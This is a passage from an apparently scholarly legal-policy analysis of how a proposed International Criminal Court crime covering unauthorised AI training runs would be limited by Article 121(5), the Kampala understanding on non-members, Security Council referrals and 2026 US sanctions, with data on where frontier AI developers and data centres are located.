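Most of the arguments for the one-state reading would also not apply to an AI development crime. AI development was not on the list of crimes in 1998, so nobody could argue that members accepted jurisdiction over it when they joined. There is no provision like the old Article 5(2) requiring states to set special conditions for trying it. Global Challenges Foundation's *Reform of the ICC's jurisdiction over the crime of aggression*, a 2025 briefing that favours wider jurisdiction, makes the same distinction between aggression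 and crimes that are entirely new to the treaty.

Some lawyers wanted to set the exclusion clause aside for aggression. Manson, a colleague who disagreed with them, reported that they would exempt only the first adoption of provisions on that crime. The clause would still govern new crimes and later changes to existing ones, so an AI executive who relied on it would have support from both sides of the Kampala dispute.

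The strict side would also lose an argument. Akande invoked the *Monetary Gold* principle, from a 1954 judgment of the International Court of Justice, that an international court cannot rule on a state's legal responsibility without that state's consent. A conviction for aggression requires a finding that a state committed an act of aggression. Reisinger Coracini doubted that the principle applied even to aggression, because the verdict decides only an individual's guilt. Judges in a case about a private company's training run would not normally need to find that any state had broken the law, so the principle would matter little or not at all.

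That loss would not change much, because the wording of the clause alone could support the strict reading for an AI crime. Only Reisinger Coracini's narrower reading would give the Court a general basis for trying the British director in Frankfurt or the German director in Manchester. A judge could adopt it, but the sponsors of an AI crime would be unwise to rely on that when deciding which states' acceptance they need.

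The governments most interested in the strict reading would probably also try to have it confirmed in writing again. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom defended that reading together in 2017. If the sponsors wanted to adopt the crime by consensus, any of them could demand a sentence confirming that the offence would not apply to its nationals or territory until it accepted the amendment.

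## Non-member states, Security Council referrals and states that join later

The exclusion clause in Article 121(5) protects "a State Party which has not accepted the amendment". The United States and China are not States Parties, so on a literal reading the clause does not protect their citizens. If Germany had accepted the AI development crime and the United Kingdom had not, the Court could try an American who directed an illegal training run in Frankfurt, but not a Briton who did the same.

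States have closed this gap each time they have added to the Court's crimes since 2010. They did so in the treaty itself for aggression, but only in the preambles of resolutions for the new war crimes, and it is not entirely certain that the judges would have to follow those preambles.

### The odd result of a literal reading

If an American and a British executive ordered the Frankfurt run together, the American would stand trial alone.

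On this reading, the United States could protect its executives from the new crime by joining the Court and then refusing the amendment. It is unlikely to join just to protect them, because it would also have to accept jurisdiction over Americans anywhere in the world for genocide and crimes against humanity and, within seven years, for war crimes.

The literal reading is not absurd, because a say over new crimes could be part of what members get in return for funding the Court, their duty to arrest its suspects and its jurisdiction over their own citizens. The Court can try citizens of non-members for the existing crimes when they commit them on a member's territory. Germany could also prosecute an American in its own courts for breaking German law in Frankfurt.

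Non-members have no vote on a new crime. That mattered less for genocide and the older war crimes, which most states already regarded as crimes when they wrote the Rome Statute. An AI development crime would have no such history, and it would be hard to justify giving a government that could vote against it more protection than one that could not vote at all.

### The Kampala understanding

The Review Conference dealt with the problem in June 2010, in resolution RC/Res.5, which made it a war crime to use poison, gas or expanding bullets in civil wars. The preamble restates Article 121(5) and confirms the conference's understanding that, for this amendment, the principle protecting a member that has not accepted it "applies also in respect of States that are not parties to the Statute".

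The understanding covers territory as well as nationality. If an American volunteer fires expanding bullets in a civil war in an accepting state, the Court cannot try the volunteer for that crime. It also cannot try a German who does the same in a civil war in a non-member state, even though Germany has accepted the amendment. Accepting states therefore gave up some jurisdiction over their own citizens abroad to treat non-member states the same as members that have not accepted the amendment.

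The Assembly used the same formula when it added three kinds of weapon in 2017 and the starvation of civilians in 2019.

For a non-member state, Article 15 *bis*(5) bars the Court from trying aggression "when committed by that State's nationals or on its territory". The Global Challenges Foundation pointed out that this applies even when the victim is a member state. It added that national courts cannot easily fill the gap, because sitting heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have immunity in other countries' courts. The head of an AI company has no such immunity, so a German court could try an American executive for an illegal training run in Frankfurt if Germany had made it an offence and had the executive in custody.

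### The legal weight of a preamble

The text of the new war crimes contains no limit for non-members. The Assembly of States Parties' list of 2010 proposals shows the text for Article 8, which consists of three entries on poison, gas and bullets. Governments that accept the amendment accept those entries. The understanding appears only in the resolution that adopted the entries.

A preamble normally explains why a body is acting rather than laying down rules. Article 21 requires the judges to apply the Rome Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the Court's rules of procedure first, then other treaties and principles of law, but it does not list resolutions. Governments think a paragraph's placement matters, since France fought in 2017 to move one on the judges' independence into a preamble.

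A defendant from a non-member state would argue that the understanding counts as an agreement among the members about what the treaty means. This argument is stronger for the understanding than for the 2017 resolution on aggression, because the conference adopted the understanding together with the crimes it limits and the Assembly later repeated it for further amendments. States also knew about the limit when they ratified the amendments.

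The prosecutor would reply that interpretation must start from the text. Article 121(5) refers to a "State Party", and the treaty elsewhere uses a different phrase for states that have not joined. Extending the clause to those states looks more like changing the treaty than interpreting it, and only an amendment can change it. The defence could answer that states creating a new crime are free to decide how far the Court's jurisdiction over it extends, but those states could have written the limit into the amendment, as they did for aggression.

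The judges would probably follow the understanding, though they would be free to disagree with it. It restricts the Court's power, and states adopted it by consensus. If the judges ignored it, the Court would be trying citizens of states that never consented, after its members had said in writing that it would not.

The 2010 understanding, by its terms, covers only the 2010 amendment. If states adopted an AI crime without a similar statement, a prosecutor could rely on the literal wording of Article 121(5) and treat the omission as deliberate.

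### Nine training runs

Adding the United States to the earlier example gives nine combinations of a director's nationality and the place of the run. Germany has accepted the AI crime, the United Kingdom is a member that has not, and the United States is a non-member. The table shows which crimes the Court could try under the strict reading of the exclusion clause when a member state refers the case or the prosecutor opens it. The entries for existing crimes are for a war crime committed by the same person in the same place.

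| Suspect | In Germany | In the United Kingdom | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Existing crimes; AI crime with or without the understanding | Existing crimes only | Existing crimes; AI crime only without the understanding |
| British | Existing crimes only | Existing crimes only | Existing crimes only |
| American | Existing crimes; AI crime only without the understanding | Existing crimes only | None |

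The Court has jurisdiction over the existing crimes in eight of the nine cases, because one link to any member state is enough. Only the American acting in the United States has no such link.

Read literally, the exclusion clause removes all five cases involving the United Kingdom, a member that has not accepted the amendment. The American in the United States is out of reach even without the clause, because no accepting state is involved. The Court could still try the other three: the German in Germany, the German in the United States and the American in Germany. Each is linked by nationality or territory to Germany, which has accepted the amendment.

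With the understanding, only the German in Germany remains within the Court's jurisdiction. The American in Germany is excluded because of nationality, and the German in the United States because of territory.

A count of real states shows how much the understanding removes. There are 195 states if one takes the 193 members of the United Nations and adds Palestine and the Cook Islands, which belong to the Court but not to the UN. Of these, 125 are members of the Court and 70 are not, and there are 38,025 possible combinations of nationality and place. If 30 members accepted the AI crime, the Court's reach would be:

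| | Combinations within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existing crimes | 33,125 | 87% |
| AI crime, read literally | 5,100 | 13% |
| AI crime, with the understanding | 900 | 2% |

As before, the count treats a German acting in Germany and a German acting in Fiji as equally likely, so the shares are a poor guide to how many actual runs the Court could reach. But the understanding would remove more than four fifths of the combinations that the literal reading leaves open.

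### Security Council referrals

The Security Council can refer a situation in any country, and the territory and nationality requirements in Article 12(2) then do not apply. Article 15 *ter* covers referrals for aggression separately. Under an understanding attached to the Kampala resolution on aggression, the Court has jurisdiction in such referrals "irrespective of whether the State concerned has accepted the Court's jurisdiction".

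States adopted no such statement for the new war crimes. Article 121(5) says that the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" and makes no exception for referrals, so it is unclear whether a referral would override the exclusion clause for an AI crime.

The best argument that a Security Council referral would give the Court jurisdiction despite the clause in Article 121(5) is that the clause protects states from jurisdiction they have not consented to, and a referral does not depend on consent. The clause uses the same two links as Article 12(2), territory and nationality, which matter only when a member state or the prosecutor starts the case. Reading the clause literally, so that it also blocked referrals, would have another strange result. If the United Kingdom, a member state, had not accepted the amendment, the Council could not refer an illegal run by British citizens there, but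 it could refer one by Americans in the United States, which has not joined the Court.

The contrary argument relies on Article 13, which allows the Court to act on a referral only "in accordance with the provisions of this Statute". Article 121(5) is one of those provisions, and the Council cannot change it by referring a situation to the Court. The defence could also argue that states would not have needed an express rule for referrals of aggression if a referral already overrode every limit based on consent.

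The first view seems stronger, partly because states may have written the rule for aggression only to avoid doubt. But a defendant from a non-accepting state could also object on grounds of fairness. Article 22 allows a conviction only if the conduct was a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place. The Council usually refers events that have already happened, and its 2005 referral of Darfur covered events since July 2002. Referring past events causes little difficulty for genocide, which is a crime under general international law whether or not a state has joined the Court. A director in a country that had never accepted the AI crime could argue that no such prohibition applied there at the time of the training run.

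These questions may never matter for the largest developers, because a referral needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China could each veto a referral involving their own companies, as could France, Russia and the United Kingdom.

The Council has referred only two situations to the Court, Darfur and Libya. The United States abstained on Darfur and supported the Libya referral in 2011, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* recalled. Both resolutions gave other non-member states exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel who took part in authorised operations there. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria.

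A referral of an AI company would therefore be plausible only if the company were based in a country that has no veto and no close ally willing to use one. For example, if the United States and China had agreed on limits on AI training, both might want to stop a developer elsewhere from exceeding them. The Council would also have to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which means treating the situation as a threat to peace.

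### Declarations by non-member states

Under Article 12(3), a non-member can lodge a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction without joining, as Ukraine once did. A declaration that expressly covered the AI crime should remove the protection that the Kampala understanding would otherwise give that state. The understanding puts non-members in the same position as members that have not accepted the amendment, and those members lose their protection when they accept it. A declaration is the closest a non-member can come to accepting the amendment.

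The wording leaves some room for doubt, because a state that lodges a declaration is still not a party. For aggression, non-party status is decisive because Article 15 *bis*(5) makes no exception for declarations. The Global Challenges Foundation noted that a declaration by the victim state does not help if the aggressor is a non-member. The amendment that five states proposed in April 2025 would have changed this by letting a non-member supply the necessary link by declaring that it accepted the new rules.

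A declaration by one state would allow the Court to try only some cases. If India, a non-member, accepted jurisdiction over the AI crime, the Court could try an Indian or a German director for an illegal run in India. With the understanding in place, it could not try an American director for such a run, because the United States would not have accepted jurisdiction over the crime.

The state would also need to name the new crime. Under the Court's rules, a declaration covers all the Article 5 crimes relevant to the situation, which stops a government from accepting jurisdiction only over the crimes its enemies have committed. It is much less certain that an open-ended declaration made before 2030 would cover a crime added in 2030, because the government could not have known what it was accepting.

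Members cannot use Article 12(3). If a foreign company carried out a dangerous run near London, the United Kingdom could not accept jurisdiction over that one incident. It would have to accept the amendment and wait a year for it to take effect. If the same thing happened in India, which is not a member, India could lodge a declaration that week and have it cover the run, as long as the crime was already in the treaty at the time.

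### States that join after the amendment

Under the default rule in Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins the Court after an AI crime has entered into force becomes a party to the treaty as amended unless it expresses "a different intention". It is also bound by the unamended treaty in its relations with parties that never accepted the amendment.

The preamble to RC/Res.5 cites Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and confirms that a state joining the Rome Statute later may decide, when it joins, whether to accept the new war crimes. This makes it harder to argue that refusing them would be a reservation, which Article 120 of the Statute forbids.

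In practice, states have treated accepting an amendment as a separate step from joining the Statute. Palestine joined in 2015, nearly two years after the aggression amendments first took effect, but still deposited its own acceptance in June 2016, which counted towards the 30 needed to activate the crime. Ukraine accepted the same amendments and then became a member on 1 January 2025. In June 2025 the Global Challenges Foundation recorded that the amendments were still not in force for Ukraine, though they would have applied from its first day as a member if joining had been enough.

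Suppose India joined in 2035, five years after the AI crime first took effect. If the adopting resolution repeated the line from RC/Res.5 that lets later members choose whether to accept an amendment, India could join without accepting the crime. If the resolution omitted that line and India said nothing, a prosecutor could argue that Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties made India an accepting state. India could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to its instrument of accession stating whether it accepts the amendment.

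An amendment under Article 121(4), by contrast, changes the treaty for every member once it is in force, so a state that joins afterwards cannot choose the older version.

### The American demand to exempt all non-members

The protections described so far apply to new crimes. The United States wants non-members to have the same protection for existing crimes, so that the Court could not try their citizens even for genocide committed on a member's territory.

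*ICC shuns US demands to drop Israel war crimes probe* (Asem, 2025) reports that a diplomat from an EU country presented the US demands to member states in November 2025, the month before the Assembly's December session. The demands were to amend the Rome Statute so that the Court could not prosecute citizens of non-members, and to end the investigations in Palestine and Afghanistan. Some governments did not want to agree to an amendment but wanted to leave the possibility open, hoping to delay sanctions. The Assembly instead adopted by consensus a declaration defending the treaty, which mentioned dialogue with non-members only once. A diplomat told Asem that many states saw little reason to stay in a court that would change its treaty to satisfy those calling for sanctions.

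Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the US wants. In *US threatens new ICC sanctions unless court pledges not to prosecute Trump* (Pamuk, 2025), a US official spoke of protecting the president and his top officials. *Trump wants the ICC to change Rome Statute rules* (Al Jazeera, 2026) described an exemption for all Americans, including current and former heads of state, and for citizens of other non-members such as Israel. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called for a narrower change that would exempt sitting heads of state but would not protect the head of an AI company.

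Kersten, writing in Justice in Conflict, listed cases that the broader exemption would end. The warrants for Netanyahu and Putin would lapse because Israel and Russia are not members. The case against Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar's military leader, for whom the prosecutor requested a warrant in 2024, would also end. Myanmar is not a member either, but many Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, which is a member. Kersten also noted that the judges had recently ended the inquiry into alleged American crimes in Afghanistan, so the United States had obtained part of what it wanted without an amendment.

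#### The October sanctions

On 9 October 2026 the United States, which had previously sanctioned individual officials of the Court, put the Court itself on its sanctions list. The measure blocks any property the Court has under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with the Court. According to IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the US Treasury also issued licences for pensions, detainees and information technology, including cloud computing and software.

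Another licence allows the activities needed to keep the Court running for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department said this would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

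The Assembly's Bureau, its 21-member steering body, called on the United States to revoke the sanctions immediately, according to the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. Some governments seemed less firm. El Observador GT's *Guatemala circula propuesta para limitar facultades de la CPI* (2026) said on 23 November that Guatemala had shown diplomats in The Hague a proposal to limit the Court's powers in line with American and Israeli positions. The next day, Guatemala's foreign ministry denied presenting one, according to Prensa Libre's *Guatemala niega haber presentado propuesta para limitar la jurisdicción* (2026). The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to States Parties to the Rome Statute* (2026), published during the session, cited reports that some members were considering concessions, through either an amendment or an Assembly resolution.

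#### The Assembly's answer on 7 December

The Assembly did not adopt the American demands. On the last day of the session, its members unanimously approved a resolution creating a contact group of up to 11 member states, including the Netherlands, to talk to non-members. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reported that the group's immediate priority is ending measures that threaten the Court's work. The group will report back monthly and cannot make decisions for the other members.

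The resolution also reaffirmed the Rome Statute, which allows the Court to prosecute sitting heads of state. Kyra Wigard, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that nothing in the text would let the contact group agree to rewrite the treaty or drop an investigation. The feared concessions did not happen at this session, but talks will continue as the April deadline approaches, and members could still submit an amendment.

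### Which paragraph the exemption would need

An exemption for non-members' citizens would change Article 12(2), so it would need 110 acceptances under Article 121(4). An amendment giving heads of state immunity would change Article 27 and need the same number.

No such amendment could take effect before the sanctions do. If the UN Secretary-General had circulated a text on 8 December 2026, the Assembly could not have taken it up until 8 March 2027, and then only at a special session. Even if 110 states had accepted it that day, it would not have entered into force until March 2028, eleven months after the April 2027 deadline. By the deadline, the members could offer the United States only a promise or an adopted text that was not yet in force.

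In practice the exemption would take far longer to take effect, if it ever did. No amendment has yet gained more than 50 acceptances. Reuters described all 27 EU countries as backing the Court, and 16 of them could block the exemption by not ratifying it.

Supporters might try to use paragraph 5 by writing the exemption into the definitions of the crimes in Articles 6, 7 and 8. It would then take effect only for the states that accepted it. Palestine could refuse, and the Court would still have jurisdiction over Israelis for crimes committed on its territory, under the old definitions. If judges applied the exclusion clause literally to such an amendment, it would also have the absurd effect of barring the Court from trying the amended crimes when committed by citizens of the members that had refused to weaken them.

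A resolution "confirming" that the Court has no jurisdiction over non-members' citizens would be quicker than an amendment, since it needs no ratification. But it would contradict Article 12(2), which the judges relied on when they issued the warrant for Netanyahu, so they could decline to follow the resolution.

The United States is asking for something close to what members have already given non-members for new crimes:

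| | Existing protection from new crimes | American demand |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Those that states have added since 2010, and aggression | All crimes |
| Who benefits | Non-members' citizens, and anyone acting on a non-member's territory | Non-members' citizens |
| Where the rule is | Preambles; for aggression, Article 15 *bis*(5) | The treaty itself |
| Acceptances needed | None beyond those for the new crime | 110 |

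For the existing crimes, the demand would reduce the number of cases the Court could hear from eight of the nine to six, by removing the American in Germany and the American in the United Kingdom. It would change nothing for an AI crime adopted with the usual understanding, because every case involving an American or American territory would already be outside the Court's jurisdiction.

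## What an AI development crime would reach

Nearly every company able to commit the AI development crime today is American or Chinese and trains its models in countries that have not joined the Court. Even if all 125 members accepted the crime, the Court could not try an American executive for an illegal training run in California. If states also attached the usual understanding on non-members, the Court could not try a British executive for a run in California or an American executive for one in Portugal.

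The crime could still restrain the few developers that member states host. It could also lead governments to write the offence into their own law, where the exclusion clause has no effect.

### Where the leading developers are

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gives each AI model a single score for ability, based on a range of tests. On 4 November 2026, the highest-scoring model from any member state was Mistral Large 4, made by the French company Mistral. Five American and eight Chinese developers each had a model that scored higher. By 23 November, Tencent and Joy Future Academy, both Chinese, and the American company Thinking Machines also had models ranked above it.

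The table covers eight of the original 13, along with the strongest developers from France, South Korea and Canada. The site sizes come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Each size is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, in thousands, that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Headquarters | Best score | A large site it uses | Site size (thousand H100 equivalents) | Is the headquarters state a member? |
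|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | California, with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in London | 60 | Pryor, Oklahoma | 310 | US no, UK yes |
| Anthropic | California | 59 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818 | No |
| OpenAI | California | 57 | Abilene, Texas | 1,019 | No |
| Meta | California | 50 | Prometheus, Ohio | 770 | No |
| Moonshot | China | 46 | – | – | No |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 35 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475 | No |
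| Alibaba | China | 34 | Zhangbei, China | 130 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 33 | – | – | No |
| Mistral | France | 26 | – | – | Yes |
| Upstage | South Korea | 14 | – | – | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | 6 | – | – | Yes |

The scores are from 4 November, except Upstage's, which is from 23 November. The sizes for Pryor and Zhangbei are from the first half of 2026, and the others are from 30 November. A dash means Epoch AI's June list showed no site for that developer. Japan and the Netherlands are also members, but neither had a developer scored in the 4 November ranking. The Netherlands matters to AI mainly through ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and selling those machines is not training a model.

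Only one of the 56 sites on Epoch AI's June list is in a member state: a data centre in Sines, Portugal, that Microsoft uses. The rest are in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Indonesia, none of which has joined the Court. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says the size threshold is lower outside the United States, so it alone does not explain why members have so few sites. It also warns that its coverage is incomplete and that one site can serve many purposes at once. The table therefore shows where companies have the capacity to train models, which may not be where they trained a particular one.

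About nine in ten frontier developers would fall outside the crime even if every member accepted it. In the November ranking, 13 of the top 14 developers (93%) have their headquarters in a non-member state. The share is similar for models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Hong Kong, Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Non-members account for 81 of those 89 entries (91%), although a model whose makers work in several countries can appear more than once. A stricter definition of the frontier raises the share of developers outside the crime. Eleven developers scored at least half as much as the leader on 4 November, and none of them has its headquarters in a member state, unless one counts Google as British.

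Google is the hardest to classify because Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but every large Google site in Epoch AI's list is in the United States. Counting Google as British would lower the first figure to 12 of 14, or 86%. If a manager in London directs a run on computers in Oklahoma, it is unsettled whether the crime takes place in Britain.

### Four cases

Suppose the AI crime is in force, a company starts a run above the limit without authorisation, and a member state refers the matter to the Court. The table uses the strict reading of the exclusion clause, under which one non-accepting member is enough to prevent a trial.

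| Case | Literal text | With the understanding on non-members |
|---|---|---|
| An American executive directs a run in California | No trial | No trial |
| A Briton at an American company directs a run in California, and the UK has accepted | Trial possible | No trial |
| The same Briton, but the UK has not accepted | No trial | No trial |
| An American directs a run in Portugal, which has accepted | Trial possible | No trial |
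| A German directs a run split between Germany, which has accepted, and the UK, which has not | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The American in California has no link to any member state, so it makes no difference which states accept the crime. This case matters more than the other three because the strongest American models are developed this way.

On the literal text, once the United Kingdom has accepted the crime, the Court would have jurisdiction over the Briton in California on the basis of nationality. It would still need custody of the suspect. The American government would not hand over someone working for an American company, but the suspect could be arrested on a trip home to see family. With the understanding, British acceptance would not give the Court jurisdiction over Britons working in California.

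Whether the Court could try the American in Portugal depends on a sentence in a preamble. Portugal has accepted four of the seven amendments since 2010, so its acceptance of an AI crime is at least plausible. If it did accept, the literal text would let the Court try an American who directed an illegal run in Sines. Under the understanding in the preamble, the Court could not, and Portuguese courts would have to deal with the matter under Portuguese law. A prosecution in The Hague would also raise the issue in dispute with Washington, the Court's jurisdiction over non-members' citizens.

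Sines is still small but may grow. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 32,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, with 470,000 expected by September 2027. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the chips there in April could complete 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, in about nine days. They would need two and a half years to reach a worldwide limit of 10²⁷, which is impractical, but the planned site could reach it in two months.

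The place of the crime is unsettled for the split run. The question could come up often, because developers increasingly train one model at several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across multiple buildings and campuses "a growing focus for the industry". One of the Google clusters it describes spans the Nebraska-Iowa border, and a similar cluster could span a border between countries.

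### Why a host government would stay out

A member that hosts AI companies has good reasons not to accept the crime. Refusing would keep its own executives beyond the crime's reach, and the member could use the exclusion clause's protection to attract foreign developers.

If a country accepted the amendment, most of the benefit would go to other countries. France had one of the 89 entries in Stanford HAI's count for 2025. If France accepted, French executives would risk prison while the developers responsible for nearly all the other entries carried on as before. A French minister could support a worldwide limit and still conclude that France accepting alone would mainly put Mistral at a disadvantage.

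That calculation depends on the size limit. If the limit is so high that Mistral cannot afford a run above it, France gives up nothing by accepting, but its acceptance restrains nobody. If the limit is low enough to affect Mistral, acceptance would do some good, but France would have a reason to refuse. Governments are therefore likely to find acceptance easiest when it has the least effect.

Countries that expect large sites but do not have them yet may be an exception. Portugal could accept the amendment while it would affect few companies there, and the crime would already apply to the site at Sines by the time it was large enough to matter. A later government would find this hard to undo, because the Rome Statute has no procedure for withdrawing acceptance of a single amendment, so Portugal would have to leave the Court altogether.

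### Moving the run or changing the director

Companies can also respond by moving their work to another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A company that rents can leave a country without abandoning data centers it owns, but it needs another site with enough available chips, and a new site can take years to build.

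Some of the obvious alternative locations for training are already outside the Court's membership. Epoch AI's June list includes an OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates that should reach 2 million H100 equivalents by 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. A Malaysian site in Johor already had 280,000 in April. Most frontier developers would not have to move, since they train in the United States or China, which are also outside it. The amendment would probably have a bigger effect on companies choosing their first large site in Europe, which could pick a member that had not accepted it over one that had. Any estimate of how many would do so is a guess, because no government has yet made large training runs an international crime.

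A company could avoid the Court's jurisdiction more easily by changing who is in charge. A German company could keep its training run in Frankfurt and appoint a British director if the United Kingdom had not accepted the crime, or an American director if states had attached the understanding on non-members.

This would not protect everyone involved. The prosecutor could charge German managers who directed the run jointly with the foreigner, or who assisted for the purpose of making it possible. The managers might argue that the crime was "committed by" a British national, so the clause covers the whole crime. They would probably lose, because Article 12 refers to the nationality of "the person accused". But a company could also recruit the rest of the senior team abroad. An engineer who only followed instructions might also lack the purpose that accomplice liability requires.

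### The case for an opt-in crime with partial reach

The most direct benefit is that a state that accepts the amendment exposes people in its own AI industry to prosecution. If France accepted, a French executive in Paris could be prosecuted for an illegal training run even if a friendly government overlooked it, because the Court can act when national authorities are unwilling to. The gain is modest in 2026, but it would be larger if Europe's developers caught up or if the next important method came from a company that nobody now considers a leading developer.

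Acceptance could also discourage people from relocating or travelling. Under the literal text, an American developer that moved its training staff to Portugal would expose them to prosecution that they would not face in California. Anyone the Court charged would have to avoid states willing to arrest them. After the Court issued a warrant for Putin, he stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa but visited Tajikistan two years later. Travel restrictions may matter more to an executive who depends on customers and investors in many countries than to a head of state.

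National legislation may be the most useful result. As of October 2024, 68 states had passed at least one law that lets their own courts prosecute the Court's crimes. Neither the exclusion clause nor the understanding limits those courts, and countries whose law allows it could also convict and fine the company. An amendment would give countries a common definition, so that German and Portuguese prosecutors would enforce the same rule.

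Governments can make AI development a crime in national law without amending the Rome Statute. The Belgian parliament added ecocide to its new criminal code in February 2024, months before Vanuatu submitted its text for the Statute. Supporters of an AI crime could cite this as evidence that an international campaign leads to national laws even while the treaty stays the same. A sceptic could argue that campaigners should lobby parliaments directly, which would avoid the 84 votes and the long wait for acceptances that an amendment requires.

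The hope that partial acceptance would establish a norm is the hardest to assess. Adding the crime to the Rome Statute would put unauthorised training in the same list as genocide, and some engineers and investors might hesitate to be associated with such training. But the United States, China and Russia, the governments that matter most, are unlikely to treat a crime that the Assembly adopted as a standard for their own companies, given their joint call in November to narrow the Court's jurisdiction.

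### Whether one excluded developer defeats the purpose

War crimes law also leaves out some of the most powerful states, including the United States, Russia and China, yet few people consider it worthless. Partial coverage brings a roughly proportional benefit, because if the threat of prosecution stops a commander in one country from shooting prisoners, those prisoners live whatever happens elsewhere.

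Supporters of an AI development crime fear that one very dangerous system could cause harm everywhere, including in states that had accepted the amendment. If so, a single developer whom the crime did not cover could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous each run is. If 14 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%. If the crime reliably stopped seven of them, that chance would fall to 7%, a reduction of nearly half, much as with war crimes. If each developer had a 50% chance instead, stopping seven would only lower the total from 99.99% to 99.2%. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think a run above the limit is very likely to end badly, and they are also the people most likely to want the crime.

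Actual coverage would be far worse than seven out of 14. Stopping only Mistral would reduce the 13% to 12%, and even that small reduction assumes Mistral is as dangerous as developers with much stronger models.

Competition makes the gap more serious for AI development than for war crimes, because a soldier who refrains from a war crime does not cause another army to commit one. If a French developer cancels a training run, its customers and researchers may move to an American or Chinese rival, which then has more money for its own runs. The crime could therefore shift some dangerous work from states that accept the amendment to states that do not, without reducing the total.

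Stopping only the leading companies would not gain much time either, and might delay a given level of ability by only months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best proprietary models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. These are gaps between published models, and the leading laboratories may be further ahead in private.

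The next developer might not have to build its own data centres. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. On those figures, others had more than 8 million H100 equivalents, over five times the capacity of Colossus 2. The owners use this capacity for many purposes and could not easily combine it into one training run, but a new developer with enough money could rent a share.

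Another gap is that the test-case crime covers directing a training run but not using the resulting model. If a Chinese company trained a model above the limit and published it for download, a German company could run it in Frankfurt the same day. The German company's director would have committed no crime under the amendment, even if Germany had accepted it.

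## Ways to widen the reach, and what each would cost

Supporters of an AI development crime could try to widen its reach within the Rome Statute or outside it. Changes to the Statute would mainly extend the crime to people from other member states. A separate AI treaty is the most plausible way to cover the leading developers, because the United States and China could join it without joining the Court, but it would work only if both governments wanted it.

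| Route | Whose consent it needs | Whom it could add | Likely time | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Article 121(5), or put the crime under 121(4) | Consensus or 84 votes, then 110 acceptances | People linked to members that refuse the crime | About 30 years at the fastest past rate | Members that refuse could leave the Court |
| Write special jurisdiction into the crime | Consensus or 84 votes, then each accepting state | Non-members' citizens who act in accepting states | Two to three years from adoption to first effect | The new text cannot safely override the exclusion clause |
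| Reward or coordinate acceptance | Each accepting state, and any state offering the reward | More member states | A few years | The state with the most to offer opposes the Court |
| Conclude a separate AI treaty | Each party, including the United States and China if it is to matter | Executives and companies in the leading AI countries | Two to three years from adoption, if governments care | Each government would mostly police its own companies |
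| Create a separate court | The founding states | People the founders could already try themselves | Several years | It could not reach most runs in the United States or China |

### Changing the amendment rule

Changing Article 121 would need 110 acceptances, or seven eighths of the members, under paragraph 4, because paragraph 5 covers only four other articles. The more ambitious change would put new crimes under paragraph 4. An AI crime would then bind every member once seven eighths had accepted it, but sponsors would need 110 acceptances twice, first for the new rule and then for the crime.

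A more modest change would delete only the exclusion clause. Members could still decline the AI crime, but Germany's acceptance alone would let the Court try a British director for a run in Frankfurt. It needs only one round of 110 acceptances, and states could then accept the crime one by one under the opt-in rule.

Either change would trigger the right in Article 121(6) to leave the Statute with immediate effect. This right mainly lets a government wait up to a year longer before deciding, because any member can already leave on a year's notice and the amendment would enter into force a year after the 110th acceptance. A government that gave ordinary notice on the day of the 110th acceptance would be out on the day the amendment took effect.

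For a government worried about AI, the special exit right could expire too early. If members deleted the exclusion clause in 2050 and adopted an AI crime in 2055, the right would have expired four years before the crime existed. The new crime would not revive it, because paragraph 6 applies only to amendments under paragraph 4.

A member state's withdrawal would mainly harm people who have nothing to do with AI. If the United Kingdom and Japan left to protect their developers, the Court would lose two of its larger funders. It would also lose jurisdiction over future genocides and war crimes committed by their citizens, unless the crimes had another link to a member state.

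#### Declaring that paragraph 4 applies

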